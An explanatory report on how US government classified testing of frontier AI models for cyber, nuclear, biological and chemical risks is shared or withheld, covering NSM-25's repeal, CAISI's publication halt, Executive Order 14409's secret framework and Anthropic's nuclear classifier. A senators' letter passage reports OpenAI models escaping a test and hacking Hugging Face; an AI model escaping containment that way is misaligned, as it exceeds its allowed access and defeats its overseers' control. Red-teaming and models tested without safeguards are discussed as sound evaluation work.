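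They also support testing in classified environments. This addresses an obstacle identified in NSM-25, which directed the Energy Department to arrange the technical and legal means of moving companies' models quickly into secure facilities. Bringing a model into a secure facility is usually easier than sharing secrets with its developer, because testers can use classified questions without showing them to anyone at the company. However, the model's answers may also become classified, and the developer could then be unable to read them.

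Testing models with reduced safeguards complicates sharing the results, even when nothing is secret. Suppose a model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks without safeguards and 5% with them. The first figure shows what someone could do after stealing the model or getting around its filters, while the second is closer to what an ordinary customer could do on the day of release. An executive who receives either figure without knowing which version the testers used could easily make the wrong decision, and a short unclassified summary might well leave this out.

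Outsiders can say little more about the terms. Later that May, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed without explanation a section of its website that described the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

### Forty completed evaluations, a handful published

CAISI had completed more than 40 model evaluations by May 2026 but had published only a few. Some accounts have mistaken the completed evaluations for published ones, including The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), which reported that the agency had "already published more than 40 model evaluations".

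The evaluations CAISI did publish were mostly of Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. Two months later it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026. Under its earlier name, CAISI had also evaluated a model jointly with UK AISI before the model's release, and NIST lists that evaluation among its announcements.

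The imbalance comes from how CAISI gets access to the models. These Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and CAISI could test them without the developer's cooperation or a duty to keep the results confidential. An American developer that lends CAISI an unreleased model without its safeguards will probably want a say in what CAISI publishes. Most findings about unreleased American models were therefore never public, even before the government told CAISI to stop publishing. People deciding whether to use or restrict Chinese models lost the most from that instruction.

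### The repeal

On 5 June 2026, three days after he signed Executive Order 14409, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". This ended the duty to share within 30 days, the institute's role in passing other agencies' findings to developers, and the yearly reports to the President.

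NSPM-11 is addressed to fifteen officials, but not to the Secretaries of Commerce and of Health and Human Services, who both received NSM-25. The director of the NSA isn't on the list either but has several tasks under the memorandum, so being left off doesn't prove that an official has no role. But the public text gives no task to the Commerce Department, the health department or CAISI.

The new memorandum's testing provisions mostly concern whether AI used by soldiers and intelligence officers will be reliable, secure and under their control. A misuse-risk assessment examines what a model could do for an attacker. The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security, for White House review and then publication "where appropriate". If the methods are published, outsiders will learn how agencies test AI but not what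 they found. The memorandum also orders agencies to set up exchanges for sharing AI data and models across several secure networks. These exchanges are for national-security missions, and the text names no civilian recipient.

In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two former officials differ on how much has changed. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, writes that the old framework sent the testing of frontier models through a civilian standards body and that the new one "brings testing in-house". Michael Horowitz, formerly of the Pentagon, sees more continuity than change in the policies that affect national security agencies. They can both be right, because Horowitz is writing mainly about how the military uses AI, where the two memorandums have much in common, including an emphasis on human responsibility. Nguyen's account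 is more accurate on how test results move. The classified tests were always going to take place inside the security agencies, but the repeal removed the requirement that a civilian office learn the results.

NSPM-11 called for a classified annex within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and that annex could contain a new duty to share test results with CAISI. The White House doesn't seem to have confirmed that it met the deadline. A classified duty would be weaker than the old one, because developers and uncleared CAISI staff can't insist on a rule they aren't allowed to read.

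Another provision could disrupt testing indirectly. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to switch off or alter a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements" and the sharing of threat intelligence, so an agency can keep testing a developer's models during a dispute if its head approves. The agency head must report the exception to two White House advisers within 30 days, a deadline much like the one that used to apply to test results.

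### What can still carry a finding

CAISI still has its agreements, and by order of the Commerce Secretary it remains industry's "primary point of contact" for testing. NSM-25 gave the institute that title, but the Secretary's order carries less authority because a Commerce Secretary, unlike a president, can't tell the NSA to report to an office in the Commerce Department. CAISI can share its own findings, but the agencies that run the classified tests decide whether it gets any results from them to pass on. Congress has not written CAISI's duties into law, though there are bills that would.

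The TRAINS Taskforce could continue, since agencies don't need a presidential order to send experts to a meeting. The repeal of "associated guidance" may have removed some of the documents the group relied on, but the government hasn't published a list of what that phrase covers.

Security agencies can also work directly with companies. NSPM-11 told the Defense and Energy departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with willing developers by early October 2026. These may include sharing threat intelligence, joint exercises that attack a model to find its weaknesses, and help with vetting employees. This could serve developers better than the old arrangement. A company whose staff attack a model alongside the NSA's will learn things that no summary would include, and vetting could increase the number of its employees who can be told the classified findings.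 But the stated aim is to protect American AI from theft and copying, and agencies are not required to tell a company that its own model is dangerous. A regulator learns what the NSA and a developer discuss only if one of them chooses to share it.

The general rules on tearlines and portion marking also remain, as does the discretion under Executive Order 14409 to share cyber results with developers. Unlike NSM-25, none of these rules sets a deadline that runs from the end of a test.

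### The halt to publication

The instruction that CAISI stop publishing became public four days after the repeal, in a Wall Street Journal report that cited unnamed sources. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report. The Journal gave the procedural reason that the government was still implementing Executive Order 14409, and also mentioned growing concern that people could misuse advanced models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman said only that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

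The concern about misuse is a reasonable ground for withholding a detailed account of what Mythos can do, but a poor one for withholding evaluations of models that anyone, including a hostile government, can download and test. The procedural reason makes more sense, because officials who are still deciding which results of the new cyber tests to classify might not want a civilian office to publish something they would later wish to protect. But that argument supports a short pause, with an end date or a review of each report before publication, and officials have announced neither.

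Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected to the lack of published findings in a letter of 26 June to the National Cyber Director and the director of the White House science office. He argued that open findings help other researchers build on CAISI's work, and that its report on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had let businesses avoid unsafe products. He did not oppose classified testing, and he praised the NSA's expertise and supported its role. He asked the administration to let CAISI work alongside the security agencies and publish its research "to the extent possible", wording that would still allow officials to publish very little.

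Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, raised a narrower complaint in August. He asked the Commerce Secretary why CAISI had been unable to publish its assessments and why the department had removed the documents about its testing agreements. He pointed out that the administration's own AI Action Plan told CAISI to publish, as appropriate, evaluations of how far Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. Citing press reports, he said CAISI had dropped this subject from its latest evaluations. He asked for answers by 1 September.

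By then CAISI had already published at least one assessment, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which it released in July. The assessment covered Moonshot AI's newest model and included American models for comparison. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, leading American models achieved full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved none. So either the halt was never complete or officials made an exception. They may have been more willing to publish because the model was Chinese, or because the British institute was a partner and could have released its own results anyway. The American scores show that officials were willing to release at least some information about what the country's best models can do in a cyberattack.

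In October, Scale AI, which prepares data and tests for AI developers, released a chemistry benchmark that it had developed with CAISI, by then renamed, as described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The benchmark has 600 questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful ends, and Scale ran it on roughly 30 models. The best scored about 67%, and models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. These results are useful to anyone who designs safeguards, but Scale published them as its own, so they don't mark a resumption of government publication or show what the government concluded about any model.

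In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. By December 2026, there was no public sign that the centre had resumed issuing regular assessments or that the White House had withdrawn the June instruction.

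## The classified cyber benchmark and who learns its result

The most detailed public rules for handling a classified AI test result are in section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The section directs agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack and to design a voluntary arrangement through which developers lend the government any model that scores above a secret threshold. The order calls such a model a "covered frontier model".

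### One model's path through the order

Suppose a developer is finishing a model that it suspects is good at breaking into networks. Under the White House's order, the model would go through these steps:

| Step | Whom the order names |
|---|---|
| Agencies write the benchmark and set the threshold | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST |
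| The developer asks whether its model is covered | The developer and "the Federal Government" |
| The NSA Director makes the determination | The NSA Director, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the Defense Department |
| The government shares its assessment | "AI developers and researchers as appropriate" |
| The government has the model for up to 30 days | The developer and "the Federal Government" |
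| Trusted partners get the model | The developer and "the Federal Government", which choose the partners together |
| The developer releases the model more widely | Nobody |

Officials designing the benchmark must consult the Commerce Department through NIST, but the NSA Director doesn't have to consult anyone at Commerce about the determination. The order never mentions CAISI. The Director doesn't have to consult the Treasury either, although it helps write the benchmark. Leaving out Commerce is more awkward, because its export-control office can restrict a model but has no assured access to the government's main measurement of cyber risk. The office restricted an Anthropic model ten days after Trump signed the order.

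The order is unclear about what the NSA Director determines. It directs the agencies to "determine the threshold" and then assigns "such a determination" to the Director. Read strictly, that phrase covers only the threshold and leaves open who applies it to a particular model. Hickok reads the order as also giving the Director the final decision on each model, which is probably what the drafters meant.

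The timing is also vague. Developers can ask about models "under development", but the 30 days of access apply to "covered frontier models", so the NSA seems to need to examine a model before the 30 days can begin, and no clause limits how long that may take. Suppose a developer hands over its model on 1 September and the NSA takes three weeks to decide that it is covered. The government could then have access before any partner until 22 October if the 30 days start with the decision, but only until 1 October if they start with the handover.

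According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, officials later reportedly told developers to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible rather than early versions. A late test measures something close to the product customers will use, but it leaves the developer little time to change the product if the result is bad.

The benchmark covers only cyber capability. A model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold, and its developer could truthfully announce that the government had not designated it. An executive or regulator therefore can't infer anything about biological, chemical or nuclear misuse from a "not covered" result. Even for hacking, the result is hard to interpret without knowing whether the evaluators switched off the model's safeguards, which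 the order doesn't specify.

### When the 30 days run

The order Trump signed gives the government up to 30 days with a model before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Many reports instead state that the 30 days come before public release, including an Associated Press report by O'Brien when the order was signed and, two months later, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). A legal summary on Mondaq gives the correct terms and adds that 90 days was under consideration in an earlier plan.

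The mistake leaves out the stage in which a covered model would go to selected partners before any public release, as Mythos did in April 2026. The order doesn't set a length for this stage, so a developer that gave its model to partners on 1 October could release it to the public the next day, the following spring or never.

The correct reading is more favorable for the person deciding on the public release. A finding that reaches the developer on day 29 comes too late to prepare the partners, but the developer can still use it to choose safeguards for ordinary customers if the partner stage lasts more than a few days.

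Banks and power companies have less reason to like it, because for up to a month only the developer and the government have a tool that may be able to find flaws in their systems. The NSA, which is likely to be among the tool's users, breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones. The phrase "other trusted partners" suggests that the drafters saw the government as the first trusted partner.

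### Who receives the assessment

The order doesn't define "researchers" or specify who decides what is "appropriate" to share. "Such assessments" could mean a full set of scores, or little more than notice that a model is covered. A developer told only that its model is covered can plan release dates around that, but it doesn't know which abilities put the model over the threshold, so it can't tell which safeguard would help most.

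Even a full result might reach only part of a company. Hickok points out that developers without a clearance may not learn how their own model scored. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), writing for a law firm in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, advise developers to consider what staff, processes and security clearances they will need for classified evaluations. A large company with government contracts probably has some cleared staff already. A start-up may have none, and it generally can't apply for clearance unless a government agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it.

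The clause does not mention regulators or Congress, though it does not forbid officials to inform them. The congressional intelligence committees can ask the NSA for a briefing because they oversee the agency. CISA's director, whom the NSA Director must consult, could also warn the network operators that CISA works with. But the order does not require any of these people to pass the result on.

Some organisations may receive a covered model without being allowed to read its assessment. The order directs CISA to help state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks, obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate".

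Individual software flaws may be easier to share than benchmark scores. The order directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, now called Gold Eagle, through which agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate the search for software flaws and distribute fixes. If the classified test uncovered an unknown flaw in a common product, the NSA could report it to the clearinghouse, and the product's maker could fix it without learning anything about the model. But the NSA might prefer to keep the flaw secret for its own use.

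### How far the result binds the developer

The order gives the NSA Director no power to stop a model's release, even if the Director decides that the model is covered and thinks releasing it would be a disaster. Section 3 authorises no mandatory licence, clearance or permit for releasing an AI model, so the developer can release the model despite the objection. The developer can also decline to submit it.

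This protection limits only what section 3 authorises. Another clause preserves the powers agencies already have by law, including export controls. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer that thinks the NSA scored its model wrongly can't base a lawsuit on the order. The order doesn't set up an internal appeal either.

Companies may also have commercial reasons to take part. Levi and colleagues warn that companies that stay out could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* adds that research funding and export controls also give the government leverage. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a person familiar with the discussions describes a framework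 that relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". No developer seems to have refused publicly, so it is hard to tell how much refusing would hurt a company.

### The framework that agencies wrote and withheld

The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary arrangement, and a White House official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said they met the deadline. The official would not describe the contents, saying that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already commented on a draft.

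On 4 August, officials went through the framework with staff from those three companies and others, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would receive the details. This left allied governments, like everyone else outside the process, without them.

Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on that day's meetings. They told Axios that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national-security risks, but that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risks". This seems inconsistent with the order, under which a benchmark score appears to determine whether a model is covered. A developer whose model scored above the threshold but trailed the market leaders couldn't tell whether the model was covered.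 The classified threshold may define these terms, and the people who spoke to reporters may not have had the clearance to hear the definitions.

The same accounts say that during the 30 days the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs, and "employees" would have limited access. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, which would make this a significant restriction because AI companies use unreleased models in their own work. But it could mean government employees, since the order asks for protection against insider risks when the government has access to a model.

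The White House also agreed to the companies' request to continue A/B testing during development without government interference, according to Campus Technology's summary of Politico's reporting. In A/B testing, a developer compares versions of a product by giving them to different users. A developer may therefore have several versions of a model in use while the NSA has a score for only one. Neither the order nor the published accounts explain how much a model can change before it needs a new determination.

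*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework excludes open-weight models. The exclusion makes little practical difference for Chinese models. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," and CAISI had already tested Chinese models without it.

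The exclusion is harder to justify for American open-weight models, whose developers might well cooperate. Testing before release matters more for these models than for closed ones, because a developer can't recall a model once others have copied it. On the day officials told companies about the exclusion, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference that he wanted American open-source AI adopted "by planet Earth", according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

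Open-weight models may not stay excluded. Officials told companies they were considering adding them, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Some open-weight developers might welcome being included. Nolan found that they worried about losing customers to closed models that looked "government-approved".

### What the records request produced

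On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that lets the public ask for government records. The group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the framework rested on (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 1 September it sued the Commerce and Treasury departments, the White House science office and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), but not the NSA. It accused the government of running a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Berg, 2026, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*).

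The science office produced 132 pages by mid-September, nearly all blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found little in the pages beyond the names of two officials who took part in the discussions.

A second response, on 30 October, released no records at all but was more informative. An agency that withholds records in a lawsuit of this kind usually has to provide a "Vaughn index", a list that describes each record without revealing its contents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list, which covers 30 records and 60 pages:

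- The framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July 2026.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, which the government cited as the record covering its legal authority.
- 28 messages to AI labs, 46 pages in total, identifying the trusted partners cleared for access to a covered model before its release.

The 28 messages are the closest thing to public evidence that the government has treated any model as covered. They run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials began clearing partners about five weeks before they finished the framework for doing so. The index doesn't name a model, and officials may have used "covered" loosely in June, before the agencies' deadline for setting a threshold.

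The order has developers and the government "collaborate" on choosing partners but gives neither the final decision. The index helps clarify how this works. ONCD said it withheld the names because they came from confidential customer lists submitted to it, which suggests that developers propose customers and officials approve them. One of the 28 messages was a letter from Commerce, so the department apparently has some part in approving partners, even though the order gives it none in the determination. The search covered only the four defendants' records, so any messages from the NSA would not appear in it.

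ONCD claimed the exemption for national-security secrets for both the framework and the messages. According to Bot Mutiny, ONCD's letter warned of "grave damage to national security", a phrase that falls between the "serious damage" of the Secret level and the "exceptionally grave damage" of Top Secret. But the White House official's remark in August had implied that the framework was unclassified. The official may have spoken imprecisely, part of the framework may have been classified all along, or officials may have classified it later. US rules allow later classification under certain conditions, even after someone has requested the record.

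Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a separate request. He told the Daily Signal that final agency decisions like this one are "textbook public records". That is a good argument against withholding the framework as part of officials' internal deliberations, because that protection normally covers advice given before a decision. But a court could agree with Hammond and still keep the framework secret on national-security grounds.

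The government refused to hand over the records despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In early November, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons. The full text of the framework does not appear to have leaked by early December 2026, and the government had not publicly named a covered model by then.

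### The argument over the secrecy

Several critics accept that the test should be secret. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which generally favours light regulation, told the Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". The order makes roughly the same distinction, describing the benchmarking process as classified but not applying that word to the framework.

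Hickok objects mainly that nobody outside the NSA can check its decisions. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. In June she also predicted that freedom-of-information requests would not uncover the criteria or the results, and the response to Protect Democracy has so far matched her prediction. She expects the secrecy to hurt American companies abroad too, because few foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify the AI systems they use.

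Others worry about favouritism. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Smaller developers fear that the rules will entrench the largest ones. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the result a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Allen's claim that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products goes further than the evidence, since the order gives officials no such power and the withheld messages concern which customers get a model early. Still, choosing the early customers is a real power if the model finds flaws that only its users can fix.

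The administration's public defence is largely that rules would go out of date too quickly. Cairncross said in CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026) that any regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" the government finished it, and he wants a flexible structure in which companies and agencies exchange information. This is a reasonable argument against detailed binding rules but a weak one for secrecy, because the White House could publish the current seven pages and replace them whenever they changed.

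A better defence is that the framework is voluntary. The government arguably owes less explanation to a company that can ignore the framework than to one it could fine or shut down. The strength of this argument depends on what a company loses by staying out, which outsiders can't judge without seeing the terms. The argument also doesn't help a hospital or bank that might have been a trusted partner and doesn't know how officials choose them.

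Reed Albergotti of Semafor, by contrast, thinks the government isn't hiding the ball because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". He compares AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of accidents, research and regulation, and he doubts that any government test could certify a model as safe. He thinks the private sector knows more about AI safety than the government does, and that the framework's real use is to give officials early knowledge of what is coming. That could help them with both cyberattacks and defences, which they would want to keep private anyway.

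If Albergotti is right, developers shouldn't expect to learn much from the test, because informing them was never its main purpose. His view is hard to reconcile with ONCD's claim that releasing the framework could cause grave damage. Both could be true if the science is immature but the document describes something sensitive, such as how the government secures the unreleased models it borrows. Even then, officials could presumably remove those passages and publish the rest, but ONCD maintained that it could not release any part of any record.

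On 3 August five Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly) wrote to senior officials to ask how the government decides that a model is a national-security risk. According to Campus Technology, they also asked which agencies decide, whether independent experts take part and how a developer can appeal or fix the problem. CyberScoop reported that they complained of inconsistency. They thought the administration had been too passive when OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and had overstepped when it suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's models in June. They warned that such unpredictability would push customers towards Chinese open-weight models.

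The Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) asks for an unclassified response within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary". Warner could probably have learned much of this in secret as vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, but an unclassified response would also have helped the companies and senators on other committees. The deadline passed in early September. Neither the senators nor the administration seems to have published a reply, though officials may have answered privately. That month, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns mount* (2026) reported that the framework was still not public.

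The administration has been more open about a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. It is a one-page voluntary promise of internal controls and outside audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that the controls extend to biological and chemical threats, which the classified benchmark leaves out. The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026 and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Such a committee is a civilian body that could use the NSA's findings, but neither account mentions any arrangement to share them with the boards or the auditors.

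On 2 December, ONCD, the NSA and CISA confirmed in a joint statement that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use, but withheld the details (The Paypers, *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, 2026). The agencies had assessed the discoveries with the companies and found no "immediate and widespread threat". Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that the NSA also called the discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption. Both descriptions can be accurate if the danger is serious but some way off.

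The discoveries came from the companies, and the statement may not have drawn on the classified benchmark at all. Still, it shows that these agencies can agree on a public warning about what AI models can do. The agencies urge industry to upgrade its security faster, but they don't specify which encryption systems a bank, for example, should replace first.

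## Nuclear, biological and chemical testing and what developers are told

The classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409 measures only hacking. Government findings about AI and nuclear, biological or chemical weapons reach developers by other routes, if at all. Of these three areas, nuclear has the longest record of AI testing. Because nuclear weapons designs are Restricted Data, an AI company generally can't lawfully hold the answers to a serious test of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge, so a government agency has to run and grade the test.

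### Nuclear tests that the developer cannot mark

In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that it ran no nuclear or radiological tests itself and had relied since February 2024 on a formal partnership with the NNSA. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) dates the start of testing to April 2024. NNSA staff began with Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret environment and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They red-teamed the models, posing as adversaries to try to draw out dangerous answers.

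Anthropic learned little about the results. According to the system card, the NNSA "shares only high-level metrics and guidance" to protect nuclear information, and Anthropic does not publish the results. Suppose an executive learns that a new model answered 30% of a secret set of questions correctly, up from 20% for the previous model (the numbers are invented). The executive can see that the model has improved, but not whether the additional correct answers include the one step that a weapons programme would struggle with. The guidance then matters more than the metric, because it can convey whether they do without revealing the question or the answer.

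In NSM-25, Biden called for more demanding tests. He directed the Energy Department to test models both as supplied and, where appropriate, after modifications such as extra training that might improve their performance. The department also had to recommend any corrective action, including steps to prevent a model from disclosing Restricted Data. The drafters evidently thought that a model might reveal nuclear secrets without its developer realising. Nobody could fully describe to that developer the ability it needed to remove, but it could instead block the conversations in which the ability would matter, without learning what the model would have answered.

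The repeal of NSM-25 ended these instructions, though the rules on Restricted Data still apply to whatever a model produces.

In early 2026 a dispute over military use of Claude put the partnership in doubt. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use the model to fire weapons without human involvement or for mass domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use. An NNSA spokesperson then told Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9* that, at Trump's direction, the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology. Lending a model for testing may not count as a "use", and it is unclear whether the review interrupted the tests. An interruption would have been serious for Anthropic because, at least in 2025, it had no nuclear tests of its own.

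### How the list of indicators became a filter

Anthropic used the NNSA's list of indicators to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email. Checking whether the labels were right was difficult because the company didn't want to give users' conversations to a weapons agency, and the agency couldn't share classified information.

They solved this with artificial conversations. The NNSA supplied example prompts, which Anthropic used to generate more, some worrying and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that it generated more than 300. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels against its own judgement. The company then made changes and repeated the process. The agency could tell Anthropic that a label was wrong without explaining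 why, though the company would still learn a little from each correction about what was dangerous.

Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported in August that the classifier was 96% accurate in testing. Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts, raised no false alarms on the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

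From these figures one can work out what the test set looked like. With no false alarms, every error was a worrying prompt that the classifier missed. Those misses made up 3.8% of the whole set and 5.2% of the worrying prompts, so

*share of worrying prompts ≈ 0.038 ÷ 0.052 ≈ 73%*

In real traffic, by contrast, almost every conversation is harmless. If the set held about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, which is too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would have roughly a one-in-eleven chance of flagging none of the 80. Out of 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects, it would flag about 3,000.

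When Anthropic ran the classifier as an experiment on a percentage of its traffic, it raised some false alarms. After events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged people who were only discussing those events. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. That is encouraging, but they were using deliberately alarming prompts, and a careful spy would try to make each question look like coursework.

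Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and doubts that the classifier protects against much. She calls the promise "security theater" in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear*. She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

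I think Khlaaf is right about design details that have never leaked, but a model can also collect and organise scattered public facts, and a filter may alert the company to a dangerous user even if the model knows nothing useful. The NNSA's test results would do a lot to settle the question, because they measure how much Claude knew, but they are unpublished, so neither Khlaaf nor Anthropic can use them as evidence.

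### The plan for biology and chemistry

Biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data. Most of the relevant knowledge is in published research, and a company can hire biologists to write and mark a test. The company is less able to find out who is trying to make a weapon, what has gone wrong for them, and what governments learned from their past weapons programmes.

Section 3.3(g) of NSM-25 was a plan to bring that knowledge into the testing of AI models. Biden gave three instructions:

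- The Energy and Homeland Security departments and the AI Safety Institute were to write a roadmap for classified biological and chemical tests within 210 days, by 22 May 2025, and share it with the national security adviser.
- Homeland Security was to supply information about threats, judge whether proposed tests were feasible, help interpret the results and advise on safeguards.
- The Energy Department was to start a pilot project within 270 days, by 21 July 2025, to provide experts and facilities for classified tests.

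The roadmap also had to ensure that nobody would mistake the tests for work on offensive weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, an international treaty, bans developing biological weapons. If government scientists secretly asked an AI model how to make a disease more dangerous, another country might suspect a breach, and the secrecy would make it harder to prove otherwise.

The plan for biological and chemical testing was weaker than the one for nuclear testing, because section 3.3(g) set no deadline for testing models for these risks. It also didn't instruct anyone to tell developers the results. The general duty to share results with the institute applied to "all agencies", but it was in a subsection about cyber, nuclear and radiological tests, so a reluctant official could have argued that it didn't extend to biology.

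The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) welcomed the work and described the department's role as coordinating the government's assessments of chemical and biological threats. But there seems to be no public sign that officials finished the roadmap or started the pilot. Both were due under the new administration, and agencies may have let them lapse. Or they may have delivered them in secret, since the roadmap was intended for a White House adviser.

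The June 2026 repeal removed all three instructions, and no public order appears to have assigned the task to anyone since. The government still has the capacity to do it through the Energy Department's laboratories, the TRAINS Taskforce and CAISI's agreements with developers. The classified annex to NSPM-11 could contain an assignment, but no public rule establishes whether the government will test a developer's next model for help with a nerve agent.

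This gap may matter most for chemistry. In 2025 Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own because it prioritized biology, and it based its views of chemical risk partly on analysis by UK AISI and the American institute that became CAISI. It therefore relied on civilian government bodies to assess chemical weapons risks much as it relied on the NNSA to assess nuclear ones.

### The evidence a developer uses instead

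Without classified results, a developer decides whether to release a model by comparing its own test results with thresholds it sets itself. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The second, CB-2, concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise to develop.

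Anthropic (2026) reported on its transparency hub that it treated Claude Opus 5.5, released that September, as having reached the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. It placed Claude Sonnet 5.5, released the same month, between the same two thresholds but gave Opus 5.5 broader safeguards. It judged Opus 5.5 to be well ahead of Sonnet 5.5 in the abilities needed for new weapons, so it also restricted some biology research that could do good as well as harm. It ran only automated tests in this area on the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, with no human experts or participants, because the model wasn't at the frontier.

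An older document shows more clearly how such a judgement is made. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had groups of 8 to 10 people spend up to two days writing a plan to acquire a biological weapon. One group used only basic internet resources, while others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.53 times as much.

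Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, and every participant made at least one critical error. Anthropic still thought the result was too close to the limit to rule out danger, so it released the model with stronger protections as a precaution.

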